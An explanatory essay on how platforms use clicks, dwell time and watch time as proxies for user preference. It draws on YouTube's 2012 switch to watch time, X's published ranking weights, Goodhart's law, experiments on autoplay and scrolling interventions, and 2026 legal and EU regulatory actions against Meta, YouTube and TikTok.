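# Engagement metrics as proxies for user preference: what clicks and watch time show, and what they miss

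## What do clicks, dwell time and watch time measure, and why were they taken for preferences?

Engagement metrics are counts and timings of users' recorded reactions to content on online platforms, such as clicks, likes, shares, comments and time spent. Platforms feed these metrics to recommender systems, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes as the algorithms that select, filter and personalise content. Platforms also use the metrics to help decide whether a change to the product was an improvement.

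Both uses treat engagement as a proxy for preference, meaning something measured in place of a quantity that can't be measured directly. Critics object that people click and watch on platforms designed to hold their attention, and choose from options the platform has picked, so the records may reflect habit and constraint more than preference. This objection is easier to judge once we know what a platform records.

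### What one session leaves behind

Suppose a woman opens a video app to find out how to fix a dripping tap. The home page shows her twelve thumbnails. She clicks one advertising a two-minute repair, finds a man complaining about plumbers, and leaves after 20 seconds. She clicks another, a proper tutorial, and watches four of its six minutes, enough to learn which washer to buy. She presses like, pauses the video and reads the comments for a minute. When she presses play again to see the end, the app skips to a video it has suggested, of a crew restoring a flooded house. She watches that and the two videos that play automatically after it, 25 minutes in all, and closes the app.

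The platform has now recorded twelve showings (called impressions), two clicks, one like and the time her session ended. Her click-through rate, the share of impressions that end in a click, is two in twelve, or about 17%. Dwell time is how long a person stays on a page or post after reaching it. Hers on the tutorial is five minutes, four of video and one of comments. Watch time is the minutes of video that play for a user, whether or not the user chose each video. Hers is 29 minutes and 20 seconds. If she opens the app again tomorrow or next month, she also adds to its retention, which measures whether users come back after days, weeks or months.

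About 85% of that watch time came from videos she never picked. The tutorial, the only thing she came for, contributed four minutes, and would have contributed more if it had explained the washer less clearly. The man complaining about plumbers got as many clicks as the person who solved her problem. The log doesn't show whether the tap still drips, or whether she thought, at ten o'clock, that the last 25 minutes had been a good idea. It is an accurate record of her behaviour, but treating it as a record of what she wanted takes a further step.

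### Why platforms stopped asking

Star ratings were the older way to learn a viewer's taste. In *Agentic AI*, a comparative history of software that acts on users' behalf, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) trace the move away from ratings to a view that recommender researchers had reached by 2008. On this view, behavioural signals arrive in far greater volume, avoid the ambiguity of rating scales (one person's three stars may be another's four), and reflect what users do rather than what they say.

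Engagement data is easier to collect than ratings, as well as more plentiful. Most viewers will not make the small effort to rate a video, but the app has to track which video is playing anyway. Ziv Epstein, the first author of a study of X's feed, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

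The belief that actions are more truthful than words is the more interesting reason. Economists have a term for the idea behind it, revealed preference, meaning what an observer infers a person wants from what the person chose. Its counterpart is stated preference, what a person says they want or value when asked. People flatter themselves in surveys, forget, and guess, and a choice at least commits them to something. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who led YouTube's recommendations, put the intuition bluntly in a 2021 post for YouTube: "you wouldn't click on something you don't want to watch". (His next paragraph concedes that people do, and tells how the company found out.)

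Computer scientists have used the economists' term "revealed preferences" rather loosely. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a mathematical paper on recommender systems, uses it for a table of values that platforms infer from watch time, views, likes and comments. The paper then models a platform whose payoff is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, so a strongly negative reaction would be worth as much to the platform as an equally strong positive one. Economists infer preferences from choices only when the options and the chooser meet certain conditions, which may not hold in a feed.

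Behavioural data avoid the bias in ratings less completely than their advocates suggest. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that a small fraction of users and items commonly accounts for most of the engagement. A system that learns from clicks therefore learns disproportionately from heavy clickers, much as one that learns from star ratings learns disproportionately from people who like giving them.

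### From the log to a ranking

Engagement-based ranking means ordering content by the reactions a model predicts the user will have to it. The model studies past logs and estimates, for one viewer and each candidate item, how likely each reaction is. The platform multiplies every estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × expected minutes watched + …

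P(click) is the predicted probability of a click, and the platform sets the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of a typical ranking algorithm has this form, though the full version often contains hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

In the simplest case, expected watch time has a weight of one and everything else has a weight of zero. If a tutorial has a 10% chance of a click and viewers who click watch for 8 minutes on average, each showing is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 expected minutes. If a cliffhanger has a 25% chance of a click and viewers who click watch for 5 minutes on average, each showing is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 expected minutes. The cliffhanger ranks first whatever the viewer thinks of it afterwards, because the score leaves out utility, meaning how good the outcome is for the viewer by their own considered judgment.

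If likes also count, and 3% of showings of the tutorial lead to a like against 0.5% for the cliffhanger, the ranking depends on the weight given to likes. With a weight of 10, the tutorial scores 1.1 and the cliffhanger 1.3, so the cliffhanger still ranks first. Raising the weight to 20 puts the tutorial ahead, 1.4 to 1.35, though the viewer's tastes are the same. Somebody at the platform has decided how many minutes a like is worth, and it is hard to see how they could have settled that from the logs alone.

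### How the same numbers judge the product

Platforms test most changes on their users before adopting them. In an A/B test, the platform splits users at random into two groups, gives one group the existing version and the other the changed one, and compares the averages. Because the split is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

Suppose the change is autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Without it, the woman with the tap would probably have left after the tutorial, having watched for under five minutes. With it, she stayed for 29 minutes. If enough people behave as she did, autoplay easily passes the test. The test shows that autoplay causes more watching, but it doesn't measure whether the extra watching was worth anything to her.

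Cunningham and colleagues describe how companies use such measures at every level. Predicted clicks go into the ranking formula. Tests of a week or two compare clicks, impressions and quality scores, and inform the decision to launch a feature. Over six to twelve months, teams compare users who have their new features with a holdout group that never received them. The top-level measures are company-wide goals, such as the number of daily users.

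The length of a test can change its result, even when engagement is the only goal. When YouTube pushed down videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken the holdout group's. Facebook did the opposite and removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than everyone else after two years. In both cases, a two-week test would have favored the option that led to less engagement in the long run.

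Experiments also support the use of behavioural data. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, and over three months time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms at the workshop reported that users on such feeds also came back less often, and that the effect lasted months or years. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feeds were also ranked on quality and other factors besides predicted reactions. Still, ranking by clicks and minutes would not bring people back if these measures were mere noise. They track something that users return for, though returning also has more than one possible explanation.

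### YouTube trades clicks for minutes

When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, the goal was views, and machine learning had made the system very good at getting them. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes the result. A user looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a video with a thumbnail of a punch and a title about a knockout, and get a man in his living room talking about the punch. The user would then try another video, and another. Each attempt counted as a view, so the total rose even when users didn't find what they were looking for.

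On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow recalled phone calls from creators who assumed the site had broken, including one who had quit a job to make misleading videos and now expected to need a job again. But just as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that YouTube extended the change to search results later that year. The search change also increased watch time, the metric it targeted, and YouTube called the experimental results positive, summarizing them as "less clicking, more watching".

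YouTube publicly justified the change in an August 2012 post by Eric Meyerson, who handled communications with creators. The post said that when people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Two sentences later, it mentioned more revenue for the company's partners. Gamba and colleagues find both explanations, quality and revenue, in the literature and in YouTube's own statements, and see no contradiction between them. Misleading thumbnails were a nuisance, and longer sessions hold more advertisements.

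The change fixed a real fault, because clicks alone gave YouTube no way to distinguish a video of the fight from one of the man describing it. Watch time did, so YouTube could correct one behavioural measure with another without surveying users. Meyerson's claim goes much further. Someone who abandons a video after ten seconds has probably not found what they wanted, but it doesn't follow that a person who watches for two hours is happier than one who watches for one. Goodrow himself wrote in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Fortune (2019) had already reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos, and that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time".

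### What platforms say they optimise now

YouTube now says that it aims for user satisfaction, which it estimates partly from surveys, and that no single signal dominates. Todd Beaupré, a director at the company, told an interviewer in 2026 that the weights differ between people and for the same person at different times. According to PPC Land's report of the interview, time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. Outsiders have doubted how much this stated aim changes. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, has argued that the platform continued to put engagement ahead of people's well-being.

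X, formerly Twitter, has been more open than most platforms about how it ranks posts. According to a description of the "For You" feed that X published in January 2026, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. X released the weights in August, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's walk through the code, counts about sixty predicted reactions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, each second of dwell time 0.004, and reporting the post minus 234.

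Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will react, not the number of people who already have, so users were wrong when they quickly concluded that one report must cancel 468 likes. For example, if a post has a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and ten expected seconds of attention (the probabilities here are invented), those add 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04 to its score. A one in ten thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.023. Reports are so rare that they would have little effect on the score without a very large weight.

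The negative weights have some merit. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed its high weight on predicted negative feedback, because people could improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. But in the published weights, a reply counts for ten times as much as a like, even when the reply is furious.

### Goodhart's law and the junk-food cafeteria

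Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the idea in 1975, is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Central banks had begun to set policy using monetary quantities that moved reliably with inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Similarly, YouTube's view counts were a tolerable guide to which videos people enjoyed until people began trying to increase them.

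Part of the reason is gaming, as with the creator who made a living from misleading videos. But a proxy can fail even when nobody games it. We can treat each video's score as its value to the viewer plus some pull unrelated to that value. A system that searches an enormous catalogue for the highest scores will tend to pick videos that are high on both, so the winners are worth less than their scores suggest, and the harder the system searches, the more the pull can matter. The proxy is still useful, but Goodhart's law means that a correlation between watch time and enjoyment in ordinary viewing is weak evidence about the videos a watch-time system ranks highest.

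Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky, of the University of San Francisco, based a general critique of metrics on this law. It began as a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019), and grew into *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), later published in the journal *Patterns*. Their best example of a proxy comes from medicine. Researchers who searched health records for predictors of stroke found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. The records captured strokes only through the billing codes of people who had seen a doctor and had the tests, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Thomas and Uminsky see clicks as the same kind of proxy for what users like.

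Thomas and Uminsky add to Goodhart's law an argument about where the data comes from. The environments in which technology companies record clicks and time spent are "engineered to be highly addictive, laden with dark patterns" (interface designs that manoeuvre people into doing what they did not intend), and financial and design decisions have already narrowed the options. Thomas and Uminsky borrow a comparison from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who likened recommendation to an autopilot school cafeteria that has learned that children like sugar, fat and salt, and loads the next plate as soon as the last bag of chips is empty. They place this cafeteria in "the digital equivalent of a food desert" (a food desert is a district where fresh food is hard to buy) and note that nobody has required nutrition labels either. They conclude that what people eat there is no guide to what they would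 prefer somewhere healthier.

The passage is a persuasive argument against inferring preferences directly from a log, but it offers little evidence about any particular platform. It rests on Tufekci's food desert analogy and a survey of about 11,000 websites, which were shops rather than video feeds and only 11.1% of which contained dark patterns. The analogy also overstates the scarcity, because a food desert has no vegetables, while a YouTube user can find a plumbing tutorial with one search. The complaint therefore has to be about what the platform shows people first.

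Tufekci turns the cafeteria into a restaurant in a second version of the comparison, quoted in *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (Ingram, 2018). The diners' tastes adjust to the sugar and they seek more of it, while the managers tell the health department that they are merely serving people what they want. In this version, the platform also changes the preferences it claims to follow. Goodrow replied in a 2021 post that, according to recent independent papers, YouTube's recommendations do not steer viewers towards extreme content, and that the news and political content people watch on YouTube mostly reflects tastes they show elsewhere online.

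The critique of engagement metrics makes several claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. One claim is that a narrow menu distorts what clicks and watch time show about preferences. The menu is the set of options a person sees, in the order and form in which they appear. To show this distortion, a researcher has to change the menu and see whether the same people choose differently. It can occur even when people choose with full attention and without compulsion.

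Calling an app "addictive" suggests habit, which is behaviour that past repetition makes more likely, often because a cue triggers it without a decision. Offering better content would not break the habit, since someone who opens the app every night on getting into bed will open it whatever it shows. Evidence of habit has to come from following people over time or from comparing their planned use with their actual use. A gap between the two is a self-control problem, and it suggests that the logged use differs from their reflective preference, which is what they would want after thinking it over, away from the moment of temptation.

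The most basic claim is that people click for reasons other than liking, even when they have many options and no habit of using the site. The users who landed on the video of the man in his living room had the rest of the site to choose from and may never have visited before, but a thumbnail had misled them. An experimenter can isolate this kind of cause by changing the thumbnail but not the video, or by asking people right after they click what they think of what they got.

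## What besides liking makes people click and keep watching?

People decide whether to click before they have seen the content. When the woman with the dripping tap picked her first video, she could judge it only by its title and thumbnail. Click-through rate therefore measures how well an item's title and thumbnail attract people, and a publisher can raise it by improving them without changing the content.

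People also click to find out what a headline leaves out. In 2014 Facebook defined clickbait as a link whose headline encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such a headline usually omits the fact readers need to decide whether they're interested. "Plumber finds 1920s coins behind bathroom wall" attracts people who care about old coins. "You won't believe what this plumber found" also attracts people who don't, because they have to click to find out what the story is about. Suppose 1,000 people see each headline. The vague one gets 120 clicks, and 30 of those readers are glad they clicked. The plain one gets 50 clicks, and 40 are glad. The vague headline has the higher click-through rate, 12% to 5%, although it pleased fewer people.

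*News Feed FYI: Click-baiting* (Khalid El-Arini and Joyce Tang, 2014) announced Facebook's measures against clickbait. It reported a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article before they clicked. Posts with vague headlines still got plenty of clicks, so Facebook's ranking had been showing them to more people. One measure was to time how long readers spent away from Facebook after clicking a link. If they came straight back, Facebook took this as a sign that the article had disappointed them. YouTube had made a similar change two years earlier, and both changes depended on disappointed people leaving quickly.

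### Confusion takes time too

People also spend a long time on pages that are hard to use. Suppose one web page gives a pharmacy's opening hours at the top, and a visitor leaves after five seconds. Another puts them below a history of the firm, and the visitor takes 70 seconds to find them. Judged by dwell time, the second page is 14 times better. An extra minute on an essay might well mean that the visitor enjoyed it, but here it almost certainly means that the visitor was looking for the opening hours.

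*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Ron Kohavi, Alex Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, both of which the company was trying to increase. People searched again when their first search failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked good next to the ordinary results.

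Kohavi and colleagues explained the puzzle by splitting the query count into its factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here is one burst of searching. People want their answer in as few queries as possible, so queries per session should fall when a search engine improves. Sessions per user should rise, because people return to an engine that works. The total number of queries depends on both, but a short test mostly picks up the change in queries per session. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20,000 queries. If bad results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the same users later have 15% fewer sessions, the total falls to 18,700, but the test will have ended before then.

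The authors recommended sessions per user as the better guide. As at YouTube, the team could use one behavioural measure to correct another. But they could choose the right measure only because they knew that people with a question want to finish searching. It is much less clear whether someone who opens a video app on a Sunday afternoon wants a short session or a long one, so a rise in minutes watched could be a good or bad sign.

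### Staying with something unwanted

*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) names two states in which viewers neither leave at once nor become absorbed. In hesitation, a person is unsure whether something interests them and needs extra thought to decide. In tolerance, initial curiosity leads a person to carry on with an item that turns out to be unwanted. Counting every click as a success includes clicks made in both states.

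The team first surveyed users of CSDN, a large online community for Chinese software developers, and received 5,556 valid responses in the first round and 2,879 in the second. Of these respondents, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation. 59% felt annoyed or thought they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then found it didn't interest them, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening.

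I would not put much weight on that last figure.

This result comes from a yes-or-no question that describes an unpleasant experience and asks people whether they would put up with it indefinitely. Software developers may also be quicker than most people to find fault with software. The surveys were more useful for finding a signal that a platform can detect in its logs without asking anyone. 88% of respondents agreed that skimming or speeding through a video, and so watching far less of it than usual, suggests a lack of interest.

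Zou and colleagues then looked for the signal in data from Taobao, a shopping site, and Kuaishou, a short-video app. Users who showed more tolerance one week were more likely to be less active the next. On Taobao, however, the team measured activity by the number of items a user clicked, and tolerance by the number clicked with no purchase or other follow-up. The users with the most tolerance were therefore often those who had clicked a lot that week, and such users tend to click less the next week whatever they think of the recommendations.

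The best evidence comes from A/B tests on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of active users. Its ranking model had treated every click as a positive training example. The researchers kept that label only when the viewer watched a larger share of the video than they did on average, and tried two ways of handling the other clicks.

Suppose the model gave a video a probability p = 0.2 of a positive response, and a man clicked on it but soon stopped watching. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Under the old label, his click was a positive example, so the penalty was 1.61 and training raised p for similar videos. The first version of the test made his click a negative example, so the penalty was 0.22 and training lowered p. The second version kept the click as a positive example but multiplied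 its penalty by a number between 0 and 1, which was smaller the further his viewing fell below his own average. If that number was 0.3, the penalty was 0.48, and training still raised p, but by less.

Each version ran on two groups of 80,000 users for seven days. Next-day retention, the share of one day's users who are active the day after, rose by an average of 0.67% and 0.36% in the groups where abandoned clicks became negatives, and by 0.15% and 0.58% in the others. Daily results varied widely, from a fall of 1.82% to a rise of 2.70% in the third group. But retention rose in 21 of the 28 daily results and on average in all four groups, so the effect is probably real, though small and measured over a very short period.

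Meanwhile, the total time people spent on the platform fell by between 1.2% and 1.8% in three of the groups and barely changed in the other. A company would have rejected the change if it looked at time spent, but adopted it if it looked at retention. Zou and colleagues suggest that people cut time they had been wasting. The length of the videos may also explain the drop.

### Long videos have a head start

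Watch time favors longer videos, a problem called duration bias. Suppose a woman gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute, then watches a fifteen-second clip to the end. The video she abandoned gets 60 seconds of watch time and the clip she finished gets 15. However good the clip is, she would have to play it four times to reach 60 seconds.

Dividing watch time by the length of the video corrects for this, giving the clip 100% and the long video 10%. But it also favours short videos, because they can end before the viewer has made up her mind. If she needs ten seconds to recognise that a video is bad, a bad twelve-second clip scores 83%, while a bad ten-minute video scores less than 2%. If she happily watches half of a two-hour lecture, the lecture scores 50%, well below the bad clip.

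Zou and colleagues mention two more careful corrections to watch time by other researchers. One compares each viewing with other viewings of videos of about the same length. If most people leave ten-minute videos within 40 seconds, watching for a full minute is a mildly good sign, and if nearly everyone finishes fifteen-second clips, finishing one means little. The other estimates how long the viewer would have kept watching if the video had not ended. Both are improvements, but they correct only for length, so they can't distinguish a viewer who stays for a minute because the introduction is confusing from one who stays because it is good.

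The researchers defined tolerance using the share of each video watched, without adjusting for length. This could have taught the model to favour shorter videos, which are easier to finish. That alone might reduce the time people spend on the platform, even if they had valued the time they no longer spend there. Better recommendations are still a reasonable explanation for the rise in retention, but the fall in time spent is weaker evidence of them than it looks.

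### Features that keep a session going

Everything so far concerns what people were watching. Platforms can also change how much people watch without changing any of the videos.

Autoplay keeps people watching by starting the next video unless they stop it. This increases watch time and session length but doesn't necessarily change click-through rate.

Endless scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, which removes the moment when people would consider whether they want another page. This raises time spent and impressions. More impressions give people more chances to like or comment, so a platform can collect more likes in total even if people like a smaller share of what they see.

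Notifications bring people back to an app when they aren't using it, which raises the number of visits, and hence daily users and retention. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), a paper on statistical methods, reanalyses a Netflix test in which about 2,000 members had some chance each day of receiving a message, such as a reminder that a particular show was out. Over about a week the messages increased engagement, and the effect was clear by the fourth day. The log records a returning user whether someone opens the app after a welcome reminder about a show they've been waiting for or only to clear a trivial alert. This makes retention less reliable as a check on the other metrics.

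The idea of unpredictable rewards comes from animal experiments. B. F. Skinner and other psychologists found that pigeons fed after an unpredictable number of pecks peck quickly and steadily, and keep going long after the food stops. A feed is somewhat similar. If one video in ten is a delight and nobody can tell which, a run of dull videos doesn't make the next one less likely to be good. This would lead people to swipe, refresh and visit more often. However, a good bookshop is unpredictable too, and we can't tell from the pigeon experiments how much of anyone's scrolling works this way. Autoplay is easier to study because an experimenter can turn it off.

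The choice of what comes next can also extend a session. *WatchLens* (2026) describes software for experiments on video recommendation and reports a user study that tested it with 1,000 popular short videos. The researchers kept the videos, the interface and the main feed the same, and changed only how the system chose recommendations on the page where a video plays. When it recommended similar videos, people watched more videos per session and spent more time watching. Sessions may have been longer because people liked the similar videos better, or simply because one more of the same was easy to accept.

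### Turning features off

In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues compared the viewing of 76 Netflix users in the United States with autoplay on and off. Turning it off significantly reduced both average daily watching and average session length. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, though they gave their opinions without knowing the results.

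Pressing a button to start the next episode takes almost no effort, so people who stop watching when they have to press it either didn't want the next episode very much at that moment or were reminded by the pause of something they wanted more, such as sleep. In both cases, watch time with autoplay on overstated how much they wanted to watch. This doesn't show that viewers would be better off without autoplay, since many do want the next episode and are pleased not to have to find the remote control. A sample of 76 is too small to show much about how many viewers are of each kind.

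Other researchers have added obstacles to scrolling. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, had people in the United States and Britain install an Android app that monitored their scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts for seven days. Whenever someone had scrolled for 15 minutes without a break, the app picked one of three interventions at random. The first was a dismissible pop-up suggesting a rest. The second gradually covered the screen with 3,000 dark spots over three and a half minutes. The third made the phone vibrate with increasing strength and frequency.

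The analysis covered 104 people and 1,294 interventions. Half the time, people shown the pop-up stopped scrolling within 7 seconds. The median was 28 seconds for the vibrations and 56 seconds for the spots. Most did not go straight back, either: they began another long session within five minutes only about 14% of the time, and the median gap was 3.4 hours. (The app didn't record sessions shorter than 15 minutes, so some people may have returned for a quick look.)

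These people had been scrolling for a quarter of an hour, yet they stopped within seven seconds of a polite suggestion, which suggests they didn't strongly want to see the next video. But the study had no group that received no intervention, so we don't know how many would have stopped around then anyway. The participants also had a financial reason to stop, because the researchers paid them 50 pence for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only once they had stopped scrolling. And they had volunteered for the study, so they may have been unusually willing to follow the suggestion.

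Compared with the other two interventions, the pop-up was especially effective for people who scored high on impulsivity. For people who scored low, the type of intervention made little difference. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that impulsive users need a clear external signal to stop, while others can stop without much help. If so, the same 15 minutes of scrolling may be better evidence of what a less impulsive user wants than of what an impulsive user wants.

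They also describe two earlier experiments. In one, disabling features such as endless scroll reduced distraction by 21%. In the other, users who had to interact with each post before scrolling to the next paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating. A platform that adopted this rule would also collect many reactions that users didn't mean.

Older research counted manipulative designs without testing their effects. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), the survey of shopping sites that Thomas and Uminsky relied on, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used software to examine about 53,000 product pages. They found 1,818 cases on 1,254 of the sites, and judged 183 sites to be using deceptive ones. Typical examples were countdown timers for offers that did not expire and messages claiming that an item was nearly sold out. The study is seven years old, and because the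 software looked for text on shopping pages, it would have missed autoplay and endless scroll. The study showed that such designs were common enough for other companies to sell them ready-made, but it did not measure how many purchases they changed.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury considered whether features like these had harmed a 20-year-old woman, the plaintiff in K.G.M. v. Meta. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

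Her lawyers concentrated on endless scroll and autoplay partly because a case about the feed's design could get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That 1996 US law shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so it probably would have blocked a case about the videos themselves. During the five-week trial, the defendants often objected that the questions were straying into content.

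Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said that it planned to appeal too. So (2026), in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, reported on 16 July that both were contesting the decision. Meta also said that it would appeal a separate verdict in New Mexico, where a jury had set a penalty of $375 million the day before the Los Angeles decision.

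The Los Angeles verdict is evidence that the companies' conduct harmed one young woman. Jurors found the case convincing after five weeks of testimony, although an appeals court may disagree. The verdict is much weaker evidence about whether she wanted to watch what she watched. People can sincerely want things that harm them, as many smokers do, and autoplay can keep people watching videos they don't care about without harming them enough to justify a lawsuit. The jury had to decide whether the companies were negligent and caused harm, not how much of her viewing she would have chosen on reflection. The answer for one plaintiff, who began using these apps as a child, also wouldn't settle that question for everyone else.

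The verdict weakens one argument a platform might make from its logs, that people who keep coming back cannot be suffering harm. The jury found that a very heavy user had been harmed. Psychologists disagree about whether such heavy use amounts to addiction.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists endless scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission argues that by constantly "rewarding" users with new content, some of these features put the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use and reduce self-control. It wants TikTok to change the basic design,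 for example by disabling endless scroll over time and introducing effective breaks, including at night.

The European Commission faults TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use in its engagement data, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. At the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it. A product team could present the same figures as proof of a successful app. We can't be sure of either reading without knowing whether those teenagers had meant to be asleep, though the late hour makes the Commission's more plausible.

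The Commission also says that TikTok's time-management tools don't seem to work, because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction. Meinhardt and colleagues tested a pop-up that was modelled partly on TikTok's reminders and was just as easy to dismiss, yet half the time people stopped within seconds. The two findings may be compatible, because stopping one session is different from using the app less over a month, and adults who joined a study and earned money for questionnaires are a poor guide to what a 14-year-old does at midnight. Still, a regulator that wants more friction should test whether friction is what makes reminders work, since the bluntest and simplest reminder in this study worked fastest.

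TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission said it had drawn on TikTok's internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts. But outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because as of March the Commission had not yet published the findings in full (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

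The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November) describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission argues that this can do harm when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that the system takes repeated watching and liking "as positive signs of interest". On this account, a teenager who watches ten videos about weight loss because they upset her would get more of them.

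In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports on what officials called the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately concentrated on ones that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They were concerned about the effect of seeing hundreds of similar videos in a row. They also said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. If that is right, TikTok was giving more weight to what users watched than to what they told it. The Commission wants the company to rely on what people explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time.

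TikTok also rejected these findings, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The legal dispute is narrower than the public one. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the relevant articles require a platform to assess the risks of its design diligently and take reasonable measures against them. The Commission can win by showing that TikTok did this badly, without showing what any user would have preferred to watch.

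All of these findings are still preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and if the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November decision as the fifth preliminary finding in the proceedings against TikTok and notes that the company has faced no far-reaching consequences so far. In September the Commission introduced the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that rule.

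## What can a choice reveal when the platform writes the menu?

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study what shoppers buy without guessing what they think or feel. Economists had supposedly stopped relying on utility, then understood as an inner quantity of satisfaction, but Samuelson complained that much of their work still showed "vestigial traces" of it. He replaced utility with a rule of consistency. If a shopper could afford either a bag of pears or a bag of apples and bought the pears, she shouldn't buy the apples on another day when she can still afford the pears. As long as her purchases follow the rule, an economist can say she prefers pears and predict some of what she will do when prices change.

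In revealed preference theory, a preference is only a summary of behaviour. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that older theories began with preferences and derived choices from them, whereas revealed preference theory begins with choices and defines consistency without reference to motives. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes Samuelson's warning that nothing in his paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", the branch of economics concerned with what makes people better off. But according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), the usual models of platform users assume that what people do shows what they want.

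Even Samuelson's modest version needs favourable conditions, and a greengrocer's shop comes close to supplying them. The observer knows the options, because prices and the shopper's budget determine what she could have bought. The menu varies for reasons that have nothing to do with her, such as a bad harvest. Her tastes stay the same between visits. And moving the pears to the other side of the shop doesn't change whether she buys them. (Real greengrocers might dispute that.)

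### Testing a feed against these conditions

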